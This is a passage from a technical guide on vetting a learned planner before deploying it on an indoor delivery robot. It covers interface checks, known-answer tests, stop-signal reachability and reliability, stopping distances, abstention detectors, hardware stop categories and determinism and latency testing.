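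NVIDIA's *LEAPP*, a similar export tool, saves normalisation, unit conversion and clipping along with the model, so nobody has to rewrite these steps for the robot. Developers can also label a value with its unit and coordinate frame, as NVIDIA's *Semantic data annotation* describes. These labels are optional, and LEAPP leaves their use to the software that runs the model.

### A dry run on recorded inputs

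Next, the operator can run the candidate on recordings, using a spare computer that isn't connected to the motors. An hour of recorded driving provides 36,000 control cycles. The test software first checks that every output has the right shape and data type and contains only finite numbers.

The finite check has to come before the range check. Dividing zero by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), and the comparison NaN > 1.5 is false, so a program that rejects only speeds greater than 1.5 m/s will let NaN through.

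The range check compares each output with the robot's limits. UniLab's *Hardware Safety Layers*, part of the documentation for a robot-training toolkit, recommends a similar check between the policy and the motors during operation. That check clamps an out-of-range value, replacing it with the nearest allowed one. In a dry run, clamping would hide the fault, because the turn command of 10 would become 1 and appear in the log as an ordinary sharp turn. The test should record the original number and count it as a failure.

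A rate check compares each output with the previous one. If the delivery robot's speed command changes by more than 0.1 m/s between cycles, the robot would have to accelerate or brake at more than 1 m/s². Hard braking may be the right response to a person stepping out of a doorway, so an engineer should look at these cases before rejecting the candidate.

The checks also need testing. UniLab suggests feeding the safety layer a NaN and an out-of-range target, then cutting off the policy's output to see whether the controller enters its safe state.

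A simulated robot can respond to the candidate model, which a recording cannot do. In UniLab's *ONNX Runtime* guide, a script compares the model's input count with the one in the robot's settings, then lets the model drive a simulated robot. If two inputs were swapped, the counts would still match, but the simulated robot would probably move badly.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test uses a recorded input for which somebody already knows roughly what the output should be. It can expose a wrong unit or sign even when the manifest is wrong too. The delivery robot could start with four scenes:

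| Recorded scene | Accepted output | Output from a faulty candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A left bend that the robot followed at 0.5 radians per second | Turn rate of 0.3 to 0.7 | 29 if it uses degrees, or −0.5 if the sign is reversed |
| A clear, straight corridor, with the robot speeding up from 1.0 to 1.2 m/s | Speed of 1.1 to 1.3 and turn rate of −0.1 to 0.1 | Speed of 120 if it uses centimetres, 0.2 if it gives the change in speed, or 0 if the two outputs have changed places |
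| A box 2 m ahead of the robot's centre and 0.5 m to the left | Position within 10 cm of the measured one | 1.7 m ahead if it measures from a camera 30 cm in front of the centre |
| A person standing 2 m ahead | Speed below 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s if it treats the person as 6 m away |

The last row would catch the warehouse normalisation file that a signature check can miss.

Engineers have to choose scenes that expose mismatched conventions. A box straight ahead has a sideways position of zero whichever sign convention the candidate uses. When the robot starts from rest, a speed of 0.5 m/s is the same number whether it is absolute or relative to the current speed. The accepted range should allow the candidate to drive a little differently from the incumbent, but it has to exclude the likely mistakes.

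The answers should come from measurements in the building, such as the distance to the box by tape measure. Export tools offer a related test that compares the saved model with the original. Exploy runs the two side by side and checks that their outputs agree at every step. Isaac Lab's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP* describes replaying data from a short run, five steps by default. These comparisons catch faults from saving the model, such as a wrong shape or a numerical difference. They would not catch a planner that had used degrees from the start, because the original and the copy would agree.

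Known-answer tests also miss a wrong assumption about delay, because a recording doesn't respond to the candidate's commands. The operator can instead time how long the wheels take to respond and compare the result with the delay that the developers assumed in training. (The candidate's own computing time also varies, which the determinism check has to measure.)

### A model that fits can still drive badly

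A pass shows that the robot can run the candidate and reads its outputs correctly in the scenes tested, but faults that appear only in other scenes may remain. Tai treats a failed check as strong evidence that the robot would not be running the intended policy, but a pass as meeting only one necessary condition.

A model that passes the interface check may still produce poor outputs. A planner that has never encountered a glass door can output 1.2 m/s in the right unit and drive the robot into one. The manifest may also list a stop output that the candidate never uses, so stopping needs a separate test.

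## Requiring that the model can signal stop

A planner that outputs only a speed and a rate of turn can pass the interface check, even though it has to propose some motion whatever the camera shows. The stop-signal gate rejects any candidate that lacks an output meaning "halt".

A speed of zero can serve as that output if the candidate can produce it. A separate stop flag is clearer, because the planner also outputs zero when the robot is waiting for a lift door and nobody needs to inspect it. If the candidate has a flag, the controller must let it override any speed in the same message.

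### Declared, reachable and reliable stops

An operator can apply the requirement at three strengths:

- A stop output is declared if the manifest lists it.
- It is reachable if at least one input makes the candidate produce it.
- It is reliable if the candidate produces it whenever the robot ought to halt, and early enough.

A model's manifest can list a stop class that the model never selects. Suppose the planner scores four options (forward, left, right and stop) and the robot follows the highest score. The training data contained very few stops, so a covered camera raises the stop score only to 0.3 while forward stays at 0.5, and the robot keeps driving forward.

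The developers can fix this by giving stop its own threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot ought to halt, $C_M$ the cost of a missed stop and $C_F$ the cost of a false one. Halting has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 0.01, and a score of 0.3 is far above it. The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which the developers have to check.

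Output scaling can also make a stop unreachable. Suppose the manifest defines zero speed as the stop output, but the developers removed all recordings of a parked robot from the training data. The slowest remaining speed was 0.2 m/s, so the robot's software converts the planner's output $z$, which runs from 0 to 1, like this:

$$v = 0.2 + 1.3\,z$$

The model's lowest possible output is 0.2 m/s, so it cannot command a stop. Even with its camera covered, the robot moves forward 12 metres a minute. A range check does not catch this because 0.2 is within the allowed range of 0 to 1.5 m/s.

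Engineers can find the scaling fault by putting $z = 0$ into the formula. A dead stop class, meaning one that no input can trigger, is harder to confirm. A single input that triggers a stop rules out the fault, but failing to find one proves little. Engineers can start with a black image, random noise and a wall 20 cm away. If none of these triggers a stop, they have good reason to refuse the candidate without further testing.

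### What a late signal costs

A stop signal has to arrive while the robot still has room to brake. If the robot moves at speed $v$, reacts after time $t_r$ and then brakes at a steady rate $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The delivery robot travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it covers 0.30 m before it starts to brake and 0.75 m while braking, or 1.05 m in total. If the stop signal comes three control cycles late, the robot travels another 0.45 m at full speed and needs 1.50 m to stop.

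Suppose a person steps out 1.2 m ahead of the robot. With a prompt signal, the robot stops 15 cm short of the person. With the late signal, it starts braking only 0.45 m away and hits the person at about 0.95 m/s. Both runs would get the same result in a test that records only whether the candidate signalled stop.

The braking rate also needs measuring, because a heavy load or a smooth floor can reduce it. At 1.0 m/s², the prompt stop takes about 1.43 m. ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots, has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. An engineer could drive the delivery robot fully loaded down an empty corridor, inject a stop flag at top speed and measure how far the robot rolls. This test also confirms that the flag reaches the wheels. If the software acts on a stop only between cycles, the measured distance includes the effect of that delay. The operator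 needs to repeat the test for a new candidate only if the brakes, the load or the path from flag to wheels changes.

### Counting missed stops and false stops

To test reliability, the operator needs scenes in which the robot must stop and similar scenes in which it must not. Close pairs make the test harder to pass by accident:

| Must stop | Must not stop |
|---|---|
| A coat covers the camera | The corridor is dim at night |
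| A person steps into the robot's path | A person stands in a doorway beside the path |
| A glass door is closed | The same glass door is open |
| A staircase leads down | A dark mat lies on a level floor |
| The camera repeats one image while the wheels turn | The robot is parked, so its images barely change |

Each must-stop scene also needs a deadline, which is the last cycle that leaves enough room to brake. The test should count a later signal as a missed stop. If the incumbent model braked in a recorded scene, the falling speed readings could reveal that the right output is to stop, so the test should use only the part of the recording before braking began. Engineers can also stage a scene with a dummy while a person drives the robot by remote control.

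The rates of missed stops and false stops should be reported separately. Suppose the test set has 200 scenes where the robot must stop and 2,000 where it must not. A model that never stops is right in 2,000 of the 2,200 scenes, an accuracy of 91%, but misses every required stop. A model that always stops misses none, but the robot can't deliver a parcel.

Even a perfect score on the 200 must-stop scenes is limited evidence. If a candidate misses none of $n$ independent scenes, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate is roughly $3/n$, which here is 1.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000 scenes, and near-copies of the same scene don't count as independent.

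The candidate runs ten times a second, so a false-stop rate of 0.1% per cycle would halt the robot about 36 times an hour. Requiring two stop outputs in a row would cut this to about once in 28 hours if the errors were independent. But consecutive images look alike, so the real improvement would be smaller. The extra cycle would also add 15 cm to the stopping distance.

Operators have a practical reason to ask for the false-stop rate. *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a robotics forum post by Julio, describes software that checks a model's proposed actions before a device carries them out. Another developer replied that anyone offering such a system should publish how often it interrupts harmless work, and said their own safety check did so in about 4% of harmless episodes. At that rate, a robot making 50 deliveries a day would halt needlessly about twice a day.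 The figure is self-reported and comes from a different kind of check.

Some must-stop scenes should be sequences several seconds long rather than single images. *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies when a robot should ask for help, points out that errors in learned policies often build up gradually, through drift or small control mistakes. The delivery robot might edge towards a wall over three seconds without any one command looking wrong.

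### Abstaining on unfamiliar input

To stop for a person in plain view, the candidate model must recognise the person, but stopping for a covered camera or an unfamiliar room requires abstention, in which the model declines to answer because its input doesn't support an answer. An empty list of obstacles from a detector could mean that the corridor is clear or that the camera is covered, so the detector needs a separate output for "unknown". A planner also needs a separate output for instructions the robot can't carry out, such as a delivery to a floor reachable only by stairs.

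Without special preparation, models often fail to abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested general vision-language models as robot planners on 6,069 instructions they should decline, each paired with a photograph. Some asked for an absent object, such as a rubber duck, and others for something impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for robots, declined 16.5%.

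Better prompts raised the robotics model's abstention rate to 93.6%. A prompt that makes this much difference belongs in the signed release with the weights, and a new prompt is a reason to repeat the stop tests. Every instruction in the set called for abstention, so the percentages cover only missed abstentions, and a planner that declined everything would score 100%. Many of the mistakes would also be harmless, such as trying to turn off a monitor that is already off.

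These planners work from written instructions and don't set wheel speeds. Research on models closer to the motors has concentrated on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, add a separate detector to such a model. It works in four steps:

1. The detector takes the internal numbers, or features, that the model computes from the image and instruction.
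2. It compresses them into a shorter list $\mathbf{z}$ of 64 numbers.
3. It measures how far $\mathbf{z}$ lies from the nearest of three clusters of familiar examples.
4. A small neural network uses this distance to choose between acting, reasoning further and abstaining.

The distance in step 3 is

$$S(\mathbf{z}) = \min_k \sqrt{(\mathbf{z}-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\mu_k)}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$ and $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread in each direction. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the centre. If familiar images have a brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 150 has a distance of 5. When the detector chooses further reasoning, the model adds details about the scene to its instruction and the detector checks again. Unless the second result is clearly familiar, the robot abstains.

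Izzo and colleagues report an F1 score of up to 87.5%. F1 combines missed and false alarms, so it can't replace the two separate rates. If the only choice is between stopping and continuing, and 100 scenes call for a stop, 87.5% could mean 22 missed stops and no false ones, or no missed stops and 29 false ones. The detector also decides only once, at the start of a task. The delivery robot would need it in every cycle, because a person can step out halfway down the corridor.

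Other detectors work while the robot moves. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, also measure how far a model's features lie from its training data, and combine this with a second detector. Their method doesn't need recordings of failures, so an operator doesn't have to collect examples of collisions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses copies of a model with slightly altered weights and treats disagreement between their outputs as a warning. Running the copies takes extra computing time, and five runs of 30 milliseconds each, one after another, would overrun the delivery robot's 100-millisecond cycle.

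These methods are promising, but their tests mostly involve robot arms handling objects, so an operator can't assume the scores apply to an obstacle detector in an office. Retraining also changes a model's features, so clusters fitted to the incumbent may no longer separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones for the candidate. The developers have to refit the detector that uses these clusters, ship it in the same release as the candidate, and test the two together.

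### Stops that work without the model

The model's stop signal is one of four ways to halt the delivery robot:

| Stop | Trigger | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stop signal | An output of the model | A hazard that the model fails to recognise |
| Watchdog | No new command within a time limit | A wrong command that arrives on time |
| Protective stop | A protective device, such as a laser scanner | A hazard that the device can't sense |
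| Emergency stop | A person pressing a button | A hazard with nobody near the button |

A watchdog is a timer that restarts each time a command arrives. If the model crashes and the timer runs out, the controller takes over. UniLab lets the controller either hold the last safe target or enter a safe state. Holding the target can suit an arm whose target is a position. The delivery robot's target is a speed, so holding it would keep the robot driving at 1.5 m/s. Its watchdog should command zero speed instead. With a limit of 0.2 seconds, the robot travels 0.30 m before the controller reacts. The watchdog can't help if a faulty program keeps repeating an old command, because each repeat restarts the timer.

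A protective stop halts the robot for safety but keeps its place in the program so that it can restart, according to a definition from ISO 10218 used by the OPC Foundation, an industrial communications body. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* explains that one person must trigger an emergency stop manually. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists both as mandatory under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The standard grades the reliability of safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e. The default is d for a protective stop and c for an emergency stop, and a designer can change these only after a fuller risk assessment.

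Since 7 September 2026, the 2025 edition has been a harmonised standard under the EU's Machinery Directive, so a machine built to it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. It doesn't strictly apply to the delivery robot, because its scope excludes both service robots in places open to the public and the hazards of a moving platform. ISO 13482, which covers service robots, is a closer match. Its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026.

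How a machine comes to rest is a separate question, which IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, answers with three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them as follows:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brakes under control and removes power once the robot is still.
- Category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on.

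Category 2 is a sensible choice for the model's own stop signal because it keeps the motors powered, so the robot can hold its position on a ramp and move off again when the scene clears. Category 0 cuts the power, and a wheeled robot may then coast unless it has brakes that engage by themselves. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for any stop in a dangerous situation. That is probably too broad, since Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* allows a powered standstill after a protective stop, though not after an emergency stop.

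Protective and emergency stops have to work without the model because the same error can affect both its driving and its stop signal. If the planner misclassifies a person as a shadow, it outputs 1.2 m/s and does not signal stop. If the planner freezes, a stop button that sends its request through it does nothing. On the delivery robot, the scanner and the button should act directly on the motor drives through safety-rated circuits.

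The reliability figures also differ greatly. Doosan Robotics gives its protective stop a probability of dangerous failure of $3.92 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, or about one in 2.6 million hours. If the delivery robot met one must-stop scene an hour, the operator would need about 7.7 million independent scenes without a miss to support the same figure for a learned model. The comparison is rough because Doosan's figure covers faults in the safety function, not whether a scanner can sense every person.

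### Is the gate redundant?

An engineer could reasonably ask why a candidate model needs a stop signal if the robot has to be safe without one. The requirement also rules out models that output only movements, including some that might drive better than the current one, and it adds false stops.

But protective devices don't cover everything. A typical laser scanner measures distances in one plane near the floor. It can miss a table edge at chest height, a closed glass door or a staircase leading down, and it can't detect that a coat is covering the camera. The watchdog doesn't help in these cases either, because the planner is still sending commands on time.

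The model can also act earlier than the scanner. If it detects a blocked corridor 4 m ahead, the robot can stop within that distance by braking at about 0.3 m/s². If the scanner reacts only when an obstacle comes close, the robot has to brake much harder, and the parcels may slide. IBF Solutions explains that the new edition of ISO 10218 requires a normal stop for routine events, such as the end of a shift, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Similarly, a robot that used its protective stop for every uncertain image would probably annoy people into shrinking the scanner's protected zone.

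The objection is right about how far to trust the model's signal. An operator shouldn't shrink the protected zone, raise the speed limit or remove a button because a candidate did well on the stop tests. The signal should only add halts. Under that rule, the gate is worth the effort for the delivery robot. It would matter less for a slow robot in a fenced area where protective devices cover every hazard.

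If a model outputs only movements, its developers can add a detector, such as the one by Izzo and colleagues, and connect the detector's abstain output to the stop flag. The combination can pass if the developers sign it as one release and the operator tests it as one candidate.

### What the stop tests leave open

After this gate, the operator knows that the candidate can signal a stop, that the robot stops in response, and how often the candidate was wrong on a particular set of scenes. The usefulness of those error rates depends on who chose the scenes, because the set will lack any hazard they didn't think of, such as a floor wet from cleaning. Developers who have seen the set may also train on it, so the operator should keep some scenes private.

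If the planner samples randomly, the rates may not hold even for a scene in the set, because a planner that stops correctly on an image once may not do so again.

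## Checking that the same input gives the same output

The determinism gate checks that the same recorded input and starting state give the same output, and that the output arrives within a known time.

### The replay test

The test runs on the robot's own computer or an identical spare. For the delivery robot, it could use an hour of recorded driving, or 36,000 control cycles:

1. Load the candidate, reset its memory and set its random seed (the number that determines its sequence of random draws).
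2. Feed it the recorded camera images and wheel readings in order, with their original timestamps.
3. Save every output and the time it took to compute.
4. Restart the computer and repeat the run several times, sometimes with the robot's other programs busy.
5. Compare the runs cycle by cycle.

The strictest comparison is bit by bit. If two logs have the same hash, the runs almost certainly match. If the hashes differ, an engineer looks for the first cycle that differs, because the later differences may all follow from it. A looser comparison allows a tolerance, such as 0.001 m/s for speed. A tolerance makes no sense for a stop flag or a choice between left and right, because any difference there is large.

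Requiring exactly equal outputs is realistic on a single type of computer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical outputs from language models when the hardware model, software versions, number format and division of work between processors stayed the same.

If a candidate passes, an engineer can replay the recorded inputs after a collision and see the same decision. The test can also confirm that the model on the robot is the one the developers tested. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model a provider is running, explains that when the model, software and device are fixed, one re-run and an exact comparison are enough. The developers could therefore ship reference outputs from an identical computer. This would help when they have converted the model for the robot, because conversion changes its digest.

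### Where rounding differences come from

Most models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit values are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, and the order of a sum matters:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$
$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

A neural network adds up thousands of products for each output, and anything that changes the order can change the last digits.

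One possible cause of varying output is the way a graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many cores. If the cores use atomic adds, each adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that the many engineers who blame atomic adds for language models' varying answers are mostly wrong, because a model usually performs none when computing an answer. Its example code multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and gets identical results.

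A robot's perception model might write laser readings into a grid map, where two readings can land in the same cell. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, the scatter operation in TensorRT, a widely used tool for running models on GPUs, then keeps one of the values arbitrarily. Avoiding such operations can make a model slower. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), a deterministic version of a small graph-based network ran more slowly on a GPU than the ordinary one.

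Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in language models' outputs to batch size, the number of inputs a GPU processes together. A server groups requests from different users, and the GPU may add numbers in a different order for a group of two than for a group of 200, so each user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The lab fixed this with kernels (small GPU programs, each for one operation) that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. In one test, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version.

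The batch size can change even on a robot, which has no other users. Suppose the delivery robot processes images from two cameras together and one camera drops out. The batch shrinks from two to one, and the model's output for the remaining image may change slightly. Processing each image separately avoids this without special kernels.

The build step can also make outputs differ. Before TensorRT runs a model, it builds an engine, a version of the model compiled for one type of GPU. The builder times several kernels for each layer and picks the fastest. When two are nearly equal, a brief load on the computer can decide which is picked, so repeated builds typically won't give bit-identical results, according to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*. The choice can also affect speed. In *Two TRT compiled engines that were generated from the same Onnx model*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, orong13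 described two engines with different average times and traced the gap to a single layer.

If each of twenty delivery robots built its own engine, the fleet could be running twenty slightly different models. It is better to build the engine once, test it, sign it and copy it to identical robots. NVIDIA states that a built engine gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, except when it uses the scatter operation or an operation that draws random numbers. Developers who have to rebuild can use an editable timing cache, a file that records which kernel the builder chose for each layer and lets them force the same choice next time.

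Moving the engine to different hardware can change its output for the same input. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that different GPU generations may select different kernels and that their matrix units round differently internally. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) found that some results varied by 2–4% between a CPU and a GPU because of the order of addition, so it records the device alongside the random seed.

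### Random draws, memory and clocks

Some planners vary far more than rounding would explain, because they draw random numbers on purpose. People who demonstrate a task often do it in several valid ways. Half of them might steer a robot to the left of a box and half to the right, and a planner that learned the average would drive into the box. Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid this by learning a distribution of possible movements. As *ACG* (2025) describes, a flow-matching policy starts from random noise and follows a learned direction towards a usable sequence of actions. With ten steps, the calculation is

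$$A_{k+1} = A_k + 0.1\,v(A_k, o), \qquad A_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $o$ is the observation, $A_k$ the sequence of actions after step $k$, and $v$ the direction that the network computes (which also depends on the step). Different noise $A_0$ can therefore give a different movement.

A model's memory can also make the same input give different outputs. A detector might keep an obstacle on its map for ten cycles after last seeing it, so its output depends on earlier images. To replay an incident 42 minutes into a trip, an engineer has to start from the beginning or from a saved copy of the model's state. If the robot saves that state every minute, the engineer replays at most 600 cycles before reaching the incident. The state includes that of the random number generator, which NVIDIA's random operation updates at every call.

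A replay can give different output if a program uses the current time instead of the recorded time. Suppose the planner estimates how far the robot has moved by multiplying the robot's speed by the time since the last image. If each cycle takes 20 milliseconds longer in the replay, each cycle's estimate at 1.5 m/s is 3 cm too long. Delays in busy programs can also change which image the planner receives, because an image that arrives just after a cycle starts has to wait for the next one.

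*Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for robot software that handles these problems through logging. The framework records the inputs that each program actually used, when each program ran and released its result, and the outputs of any random step. A replay with these records follows the same sequence, however the computer schedules the programs. Ordinary ROS software does not guarantee this, because the order in which programs handle messages is often implicit.

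### How a rounding difference becomes a wrong turn

Suppose the delivery robot's planner scores two paths around a box and takes the one with the higher score. On one run, left scores 0.50001 and right scores 0.50000. On the next, the planner adds the same numbers in a different order, which lowers the left score by 0.00002, so the robot turns right.

If rounding can change each score by at most $\varepsilon$, the choice can change only when

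$$|s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}}| \le 2\varepsilon$$

Engineers can use the replays to find decisions that rounding could change. If the largest rounding change in the replays is 0.0001, they should look at every recorded cycle where the two scores being compared are within 0.0002 of each other.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the same effect in a language model. It requested 1,000 answers to one prompt, with the model set to always choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or word fragment), and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

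If 992 of 1,000 runs give one output and 8 give another, ten runs have only about an 8% chance of including the rarer output ($1 - 0.992^{10}$), and reaching 95% takes about 370 runs. An hour-long recording helps because it contains many decisions, and a difference in any of them fails the test.

In closed loop, a small difference can grow because a different action leads to a different next image. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) ran several robot policies on the same simulated episodes with three types of GPU. The outcomes matched across GPUs in 90–99% of episodes. The average success rate barely changed, so reporting only the average would have hidden the episodes whose outcomes differed.

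The software that runs a model can change its behavior even when the weights stay the same. When Bukhari and colleagues ran one weights file on two inference engines, success rates were about equal on standard tasks, but one engine's was 3.7 percentage points lower when they altered the scenes. Rounding was probably only part of the cause, since the engines also prepared images and handled random noise differently. An operator should run the replay test with the exact engine and preprocessing that the robot will use.

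### A thousand identical records

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested repeatability on a larger scale in *Bounded-Fidelity Sim-as-Demo-Stage*. In their simulation, a robot arm carries a cup across a table and puts it on a tray. Supervising software approves each action and writes it to an audit record. They replayed the task 1,000 times in each of two versions and compared the SHA-256 hashes of the records.

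In the first version, all 1,000 records were byte-for-byte identical. In the second, which fully simulated the forces between the gripper and the cup, the same script and seed produced 584 different records, and the most common one appeared only seven times.

The first version owed its result to what the experimenters held fixed or left out:

- Every replay used the same seed, the same script and the same version of the simulator.
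- The record contained no clock times.
- It listed approved actions and rounded positions to the millimetre.
- While the arm carried the cup, the software copied the gripper's position to the cup instead of simulating contact.

Under these conditions, shifting the moments of grasp and release by up to ten simulation steps changed nothing in 1,400 replays, and a second computer with a different operating system reproduced all 2,900 records that the team compared.

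The study is good evidence that a robot's log can be repeatable, but weak evidence about learned planners, because the script fixed the actions in advance and movements that differed by a fraction of a millimetre could leave the record unchanged. Qin and colleagues attribute the 584 records to the contact solver because smaller time steps didn't help, though this doesn't rule out every other cause.

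For the delivery robot, the operator could keep one hash of the raw outputs and another of the decisions, such as stop, left or right. The raw hash is a stricter test, but the decision hash is more useful for comparing two types of computer, because their raw outputs will differ in the last digits. Rounding speeds before hashing them doesn't fully solve this, because 0.5004 and 0.5006 m/s still round to different thousandths.

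### Outputs that arrive late

A candidate can give identical outputs on every run and still fail if some arrive too late. The average computing time is a poor guide to late outputs. At ten cycles a second, a planner that averages 40 milliseconds but takes 130 milliseconds once in every 1,000 cycles would miss the delivery robot's 100-millisecond deadline 36 times an hour. Even the 99th percentile, the time that 99% of outputs stay within, is a weak guide, because the robot exceeds it about every ten seconds.

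Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, measured a small image-recognition model on a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer often used in robots. They ran it on the GPU and the CPU, with the computer otherwise idle and with other programs using its memory or storage. Times are in milliseconds:

| Processor and load | Outputs timed | Average | 99th percentile | Longest |
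|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, idle | 500 | 1.23 | 1.28 | 3.92 |
| GPU, memory load | 2,000 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 6.79 |
| GPU, storage load | 300 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.88 |
| CPU, idle | 500 | 171 | 220 | 250 |
| CPU, memory load | 500 | 178 | 209 | 265 |

Under memory load on the GPU, the longest time was more than four times the average, though that row also has the most samples and so had more chances to include a rare delay. All the GPU times would fit easily into the delivery robot's cycle. The CPU would miss most deadlines, and its times also varied widely from one output to the next (jitter), with clusters near 80, 120–160 and 190–220 milliseconds. In one of the five CPU runs under load, nearly every output took about 198 milliseconds, so the jitter almost disappeared but the outputs were still late.

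In early GPU runs, the first output took about 3.2 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 for later ones, because the software was still initializing. Swami and Chougule therefore ran ten untimed inferences before taking measurements. An operator should do the same before judging normal speed, but should also record how long the first output takes, since the delay will recur after every restart.

Published benchmarks tend to leave out this kind of variation. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026), for example, reports medians for small GPUs with fixed clock speeds and excludes data transfer and post-processing. That is reasonable for comparing model designs, but a robot has to wait for those steps too. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) found that timing can change even when the CPU and GPU clocks are fixed. Lowering the memory clock from 3,199 to 2,133 MHz raised median times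 by about 8% to 21%. The timing test should therefore use the delivery robot's normal power settings, with the computer as warm and as busy as it gets during a shift.

A change that speeds up a model on one type of computer can slow it down on another. Developers often compress a model to make it faster, and Bukhari and colleagues found that some 4-bit models ran up to 14% faster than the originals on one data-centre GPU. On a Jetson AGX Thor, which NVIDIA built for robots, the same 4-bit models were slower than the originals, by a factor of 1.9 in the worst case.

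The measuring software may also miss a problem. Swami and Chougule ran their program three times under heavy storage use, and it logged all 100 outputs each time. An external device that watched an electrical signal from the board should have recorded 200 changes per run, but it recorded 2 in one run, 122 in another and none in the third. They couldn't tell whether the board or the recording equipment was at fault. The delivery robot's operator can check the software's measurements by also logging when each command reaches the wheel controller.

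Measurement can't establish a model's true worst-case computing time. Lee and colleagues note that a learned model's computing time can depend on its input and has no tight theoretical limit. For example, a crowded corridor may give a detector more objects to process than an empty one. Even if none of 36,000 outputs is late, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about three late outputs an hour, assuming independent delays. The candidate should fail if any output takes longer than its declared inference budget, and the watchdog still has to handle delays that the test didn't produce.

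### Whether to admit a planner that uses random draws

An operator could make testing easier by rejecting every model that draws random numbers. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), a study of a robot policy in simulation, used a fully deterministic set-up, so repeating an episode produced an exact copy and added no information. With such a set-up, the operator can run each scene once and use the remaining time to test new ones.

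But the rule would exclude most diffusion and flow-matching policies, including some of the most capable ones. It also isn't necessary for replay. A random planner's output depends only on the image, its memory and the noise, so an engineer can reproduce any decision if the robot records the noise or the seed. Random draws can also be useful. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws several action sequences for one image and selects among them, which helps only if the system can tell which is best. To do the same, the delivery robot would have to fit all the draws and the selection into its cycle.

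To make its output repeatable, the planner can reuse one noise sample in every cycle or draw new noise each time from a sequence that starts at a known seed. With one reused sample, a robot stuck behind a chair may try the same failed manoeuvre again and again. When Bukhari and colleagues reused one sample, success on altered scenes fell from 86.6% to 84.8%. The drop wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests, but a seeded sequence avoids the risk with no real drawback.

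A test with a fixed seed examines only one draw per scene, so it will probably miss a fault that appears in 1% of draws, such as steering towards a wall. The operator therefore also needs to test the distribution of outputs. For a scene with a person ahead, the test could run the planner with 300 different seeds and require a stop every time. If all 300 runs stop, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of failing to stop in that scene is about 1%. For a harmless choice, such as which side of a box to take, the proportions only need to stay stable. If 60% of 1,000 draws go left in one session and 52% of 1,000 in the next, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and something in the set-up has probably changed.

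Small tests can't reliably show whether a model's success rate has changed. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a diffusion policy on a real robot arm succeeded in seven of ten attempts, but six days later the same policy succeeded in only two of ten. If its true success rate hadn't changed, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time. Bukhari and colleagues calculate that 200 episodes can reliably reveal only differences above 9.4 percentage points, while 2,000 can reveal differences of 1.6 points.

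For the delivery robot, a planner with random draws should be acceptable if it passes the exact replay test with a recorded seed and the distribution test on every must-stop scene. With 200 must-stop scenes and 300 seeds each, the distribution test takes 60,000 runs, compared with 200 for a deterministic planner. That is a good reason to remove the randomness if doing so doesn't make the robot drive worse.

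### Wrong in the same way every time

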